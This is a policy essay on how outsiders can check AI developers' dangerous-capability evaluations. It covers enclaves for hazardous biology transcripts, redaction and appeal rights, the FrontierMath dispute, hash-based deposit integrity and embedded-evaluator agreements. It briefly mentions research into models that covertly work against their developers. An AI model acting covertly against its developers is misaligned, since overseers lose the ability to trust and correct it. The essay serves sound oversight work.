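Editors of life-science journals have long had to decide how to handle dual-use research, meaning work that could help both medicine and people who want to cause harm. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*, fundamental research under a 1985 US directive was either open or classified, and cutting hazardous details from a paper was not an option unless export controls applied. Editors almost always published in full. They usually asked for more detail about safety and security precautions, and often printed an editorial about the work's scientific value.

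*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, altered bird flu viruses and a synthetic horsepox virus. All ended in publication. In a rare exception, researchers reported a new botulinum toxin but chose to withhold its genetic sequence. An enclave would treat a hazardous correction similarly.

*Dual dual-use research of concern* points out that a paper must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, which gives editors a scientific reason to resist cuts. It also says that editors should consider changing or refusing a paper if the likely harm outweighs the benefit. An enclave eases this conflict because another approved reviewer can check the details inside it.

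Journals offer few tested procedures to copy. *One Study, Two Paths* describes an old survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7 per cent of those had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that institutions said little publicly about how they carried out their assessments.

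The journals' record is also a poor guide to what a custodian would do. A journal gains from publishing an important paper, so its most likely mistake is to release too much, whereas a developer that holds its own transcripts may lose from publication and has a motive to release too little. Findings also have to be checked before they leave the enclave, because a custodian cannot leave the decision to a journal. *Preprinting Microbiology* notes that traditional microbiology journals screen for dual-use problems and urges preprint servers to adopt similar measures, so a reviewer might be able to post her findings online unscreened.

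### Who should check the findings

Atanda and colleagues propose a procedure that a custodian could adapt. Researchers fill in one form before a project starts and a second while it is under way, and repeat both at the end. The first takes under half an hour and the second about an hour. The forms lead to two scores from one to five, one for the probability of misuse and one for its impact. A grid combines the scores to place the work in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead, while riskier work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data. In rare cases the project stops. An independent review body oversees the decisions.

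The procedure appeared in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. RAND staff tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of their own projects, but these trials don't show how often the scores are right. An hour's work would be reasonable for a whole evaluation report but excessive for a single error count.

In an enclave, the reviewer could fill in the form, because she knows her finding best. A biosecurity specialist who had no part in the review should then decide whether to release it. For paraphrases and excerpts, a second specialist should decide separately, as OpenSAFELY's two checkers do. If the two disagree, the custodian can release a safer version, such as the category of error, while a third person looks at the text. The specialists don't need to know which developer's model the finding concerns, and removing the developer's name would make it harder for them to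 favour anyone.

Software could screen drafts first, flagging genetic sequences and any sentence that also appears in the transcripts. Some reference lists and tools already exist. SecureBio, for instance, treats material as hazardous if it falls within a collection called the BioTIER refusal set or if outside experts advise doing so, and *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes a web-based tool for assessing the dual-use potential of research. A search for copied text would miss paraphrases. An AI model might catch them, but it would have to run inside the enclave, and the custodian should first test it on planted examples to see how many it misses. A person should make the final decision to release or refuse text.

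### When a custodian calls criticism hazardous

A custodian that wants to withhold an embarrassing finding can say that it is too dangerous to publish. Readers can't check that claim without seeing the text, and few people want to demand the release of material about biological weapons.

A reviewer might feel as some scientists have when seeking access to confidential human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports complaints that some decisions by data-access committees at the US National Institutes of Health seemed arbitrary or obscure, or aimed at preventing lines of study that the committees disliked. Appealing was difficult or impossible. The complaints don't prove that the committees acted in bad faith, but scientists had no good way to find out whether they had.

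Developers may have the power to redact or block what METR publishes about their work. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its 2025 account of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and later its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It did neither, and METR wants future agreements to let developers redact its work but not veto it.

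The four developers had no such veto over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to the use of its information. While explaining that it depends on good relations with the companies, METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Criticism can therefore go unpublished even if no one refuses to release it.

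These agreements mostly protected business secrets. Hazardous biology gives a custodian a better excuse, so the reviewer needs stronger rights.

The custodian should say in writing which sentence it objects to, what harm it expects and what wording it would accept. It should have to offer the next safer kind of output instead of refusing the finding outright. If it rejects a paraphrase, it must consider releasing the category of error, then the count. The public can have a shorter explanation. Lucas Sato of METR gave one after the evaluation of GPT-5, listing three kinds of material that METR had redacted, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and saying that the cuts had not affected its conclusions. An outsider who sees both versions can also judge whether the cuts were justified. In its review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, METR (2025) compared the redacted and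 unredacted drafts and found the cuts justified on balance.

Someone independent of both the developer and the custodian should hear appeals by a fixed deadline. This person would usually need to read only the disputed sentence, so an appeal adds little risk of a leak.

The custodian should publish how many findings it released, reworded and refused, with separate counts for those that criticised an evaluation and those that supported it. If it released 95 of 100 supportive findings but only 60 of 100 critical ones, it would need to explain the difference. The reason might be legitimate, since critical findings are more likely to quote hazardous details. The counts would also miss any findings that reviewers decided not to submit.

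A reviewer should be free to disagree publicly with a custodian, and to say whether the custodian's redactions materially affect the review's conclusions. SecureBio promises to say this about its own redactions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements about how to interpret results. When Anthropic planned changes to its risk report in response to criticism, METR published both its original review and an updated one and recommended the original, so the criticism stayed public.

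The reviewer and the custodian could agree on the wording of her conclusion before the work starts. For example, she might choose one of four sentences: she found no serious fault, she found one and has described it, she found one and agrees with the custodian's decision to withhold the details, or she found one and disagrees with that decision. A choice among four sentences carries two bits of information, far too little to describe a laboratory step, so the custodian would have almost no grounds for blocking it.

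The exception is a finding that is dangerous in itself, because even the fourth sentence might lead attackers to the model. A fixed delay before publication, as for other dangerous findings, would be acceptable if a government body received the full finding immediately.

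## Who holds the materials and who may see them

A statistical agency has seldom written the study that a reviewer wants to check. When an economist uses firms' returns held by ONS, for example, ONS loses very little if her conclusion is wrong. An AI developer, however, often designs, runs and grades an evaluation and keeps the records, and it also sells the model that a reassuring result helps to release. If the developer is also the custodian of the evaluation materials, it decides who may check its work for mistakes.

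In older fields, the organisation that produced a study has occasionally also held the data needed to check it. Harvard did both for the Six Cities study, and an outside institute had to run the reanalysis. This arrangement is normal for AI evaluations, so a well-designed enclave may achieve little if the wrong organisation controls access.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, compared with around 2 per cent for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. The contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not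 train on the material.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But OpenAI had the answers to a test of its own models, and readers had only a promise that it hadn't used them. Epoch's better safeguard, like SecureBio's, was to withhold some solutions from the developer, so that Epoch could compare a model's scores on those problems with its scores on the rest.

In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's released version of o3 and got about 10 per cent. The difference from OpenAI's December result may have come from a change in the model, more computing power per question in OpenAI's test, or a different selection of problems. Outsiders couldn't determine which, because they didn't have the transcripts or the model from December.

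### Four possible custodians

The table compares four possible holders of the materials: the developer, an outside evaluator, a government institute and a new independent body. Much of the comparison is a matter of judgement, since nobody has tried all four with biology materials.

| | Developer | Evaluator | Government institute | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because it benefits from a good result | Mixed: it may have written the test, and may need the developer's goodwill | No sales to protect, but politicians can change its task | Strong, if developers do not control its board or budget |
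| Security | Already guards the records, so there is no new copy | Often a small organisation, and every deposit is a new copy | May have classified facilities | Has to build its own, and becomes a known target |
| Expertise | Knows the model and the test best | Knows its own tests best | Can draw on secret information about threats | Has to recruit |
| Funding | Easily affordable | Grants, or fees from the companies it assesses | Taxes | A levy on developers or donations |
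| Legal exposure | Transcripts may become evidence against it | A developer could sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement | Freedom of information requests | Claims over leaks, and court orders to hand over records |

Legal risk gives a developer a reason to create fewer records and show them to fewer people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over incidents that the state's attorney general describes as a loss of control.

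Giving records to someone else carries its own risks. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, and also warn about accounts that stay open after an outsider's work has ended. An evaluator that held biology transcripts for several developers would have to manage both risks, perhaps with a small staff.

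Government institutes have relevant experience. Britain's institute tested 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. But its American counterpart received a new mandate in 2025 that centres on national security and includes the risks of rival countries' AI. A custodian whose priorities can change might stop admitting reviewers, even if it keeps the records safe.

No independent body of this kind exists for AI evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that supervises the accountants who audit public companies. The non-profit's standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors rather than hold transcripts, though it might also be able to appoint reviewers.

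The organisation that holds the records does not have to be the one that decides who sees them. The most dangerous transcripts could stay on the developer's servers, protected by its security staff, while an independent body decides who may read them. The developer could not veto those decisions. This arrangement seems better than any single custodian in the table, provided that the independent body can tell whether the developer has shown reviewers everything.

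### Making a deposit complete and unaltered

The developer should register the test with the independent body before the first run, much as medical researchers register trials. The entry would state the model version, the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the score that would count as dangerous. The questions could go in sealed. The body can then calculate how many transcripts to expect. With 200 questions, two styles of prompt and five attempts at each:

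200 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 transcripts

If a developer did 2,000 runs and the deposit contains only 1,740, the developer has to account for the other 260. The computer may have crashed, or somebody may have thrown away runs that looked bad.

Discarded runs matter because scores vary by chance. Suppose a model averages 40 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. A developer that ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest result would publish about 35 per cent on average, even if every transcript behind that figure were genuine. The deposit therefore needs a log of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones, with a reason for each run the developer left out of its reported results.

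A developer could still run trials before registering and then choose the prompts that made the model look weakest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, and auditors might find a large unregistered run in those records. A few hundred biology questions would use too little computing power to stand out, so the server's list of sessions would be more useful. The developer also keeps that list, so someone would have to check that it is complete.

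Hashes show whether a file has changed since the deposit. These are the first twelve characters that SHA-256, a common hash function, produces for a file containing only the digit 0 (a fail) and for one containing only the digit 1 (a pass):

0 → 5feceb66ffc8

1 → 6b86b273ff34

If the independent body received the first string and the file now gives the second, somebody has changed the grade. The developer can list the hashes of all its files, hash the list, and publish the resulting string on the day testing ends. If anyone later changed a file, its hash would change, and the hash of the list would no longer match the published string.

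In this example, only two grades are possible, so anyone who sees the hash can hash both and see which one matches. The same method would reveal a short entry in an answer key. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to each file before hashing it and keeps the string with the file.

Hashes cover neither completeness, which depends on the registration and the logs, nor accuracy, which reviewers have to judge by reading.

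The last requirement is to keep the tested model. Jacob Charnock and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators need stable access to the same version after newer ones replace it, so that they can repeat a test and the developer cannot pick its best runs. They also warn that a model may change considerably in the weeks before release, so the public may use a different version from the one tested. A developer could deposit a hash of the weights and keep the weights on its own servers for an agreed period. That period should be limited, because storing an old version without safeguards adds to the risk of theft.

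### What evaluators may ask for

The European Union has the firmest rules. Its binding AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it exactly. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as at least 20 business days for most evaluations, with test sets and past results given to evaluation teams where these suit the risk and the method. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A test set might include the answer key, but Charnock and colleagues do not mention a right to transcripts in their account of the Code. The access is also meant for people running their own tests, so someone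 who only wants to check the developer's earlier test has a weaker claim to it.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make "appropriate" more precise. The levels also cover the model itself, but they differ most usefully here in what an outsider learns about the developer's own evaluations:

- At level 1, the developer makes assertions about its internal tests. OpenAI once told METR, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.
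- Level 2 adds a detailed description of the methods.
- At level 3, outsiders get the full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days to work.

They think developers could offer level 2 today, and that level 3 goes beyond the best current practice. For biology, they suggest showing high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. Their lists don't include answer keys or rubrics, even at level 3, so a developer could meet them and a reviewer still couldn't tell whether the grader had marked an answer fairly.

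A January 2026 auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues defines four levels of audit, ranked by how much they rely on what the company says. The first level matches the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet reach the third or fourth level. For information too sensitive to share directly, the proposal suggests showing it to part of the audit team on site or having an AI system summarise it. On-site access would suit biology materials better than a summary, because a biologist can't check an answer key without seeing the key itself.

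The RUSI framework by Hurel and colleagues lists evaluation data and results among the things outsiders might see, and matches each type of access with its security risks. Google supported the work, which drew on 39 experts. A custodian could use the framework to plan safeguards, but the report deliberately does not define "sufficient access", so a reviewer could not use it to demand a transcript.

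Neither proposal is legally binding. Audit laws such as Illinois's are, but they would help a reviewer of biology tests only if they let the auditor inspect the underlying records rather than a company's description of them.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to give outsiders what Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the pledge first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes those steps as voluntary.

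Even employee-like access might not include hazardous biology, which a company may withhold from most of its own staff.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full reports and would redact confidential information.

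The companies also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent a single team of biologists from reviewing tests across the industry.

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

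OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the agreements give outsiders some access to records of individual sessions:

- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests of model alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff may review selected evaluations, raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts over six weeks from early December.
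- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include records of training and evaluation sessions.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models work covertly against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets, and training results with reasoning and rewards among the things they may see.

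The fourth, Goodfire, will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This is more than outsiders usually got before, but it falls well short of the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further requests. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described METR's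 assignment as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

The table shows how far each arrangement goes.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Transcripts | Grading materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Act is; companies choose whether to sign the Code | No clear right | Test sets and past results, where appropriate |
| Charnock and colleagues' levels | No | At the highest level | Methods and thresholds; answer keys and rubrics not named |
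| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | No | In proportion to the audit | In proportion to the audit |
| RUSI's framework | No | No entitlement | No entitlement |
| September pledges | No | Implied by employee-like access | Implied by employee-like access |
| OpenAI's pilots | On the parties to each agreement | Yes, within limits | Selected alignment tests; rewards from training |

OpenAI's first phase covers alignment and safeguards, so even the agreements that include access to transcripts do not guarantee biologists access to the records of biology tests. These agreements could still serve as a model. Transluce will say publicly which access requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. A similar agreement for biology would also have to cover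 answer keys, rubrics and grader instructions, and let someone outside the company rule on any request the company refuses.
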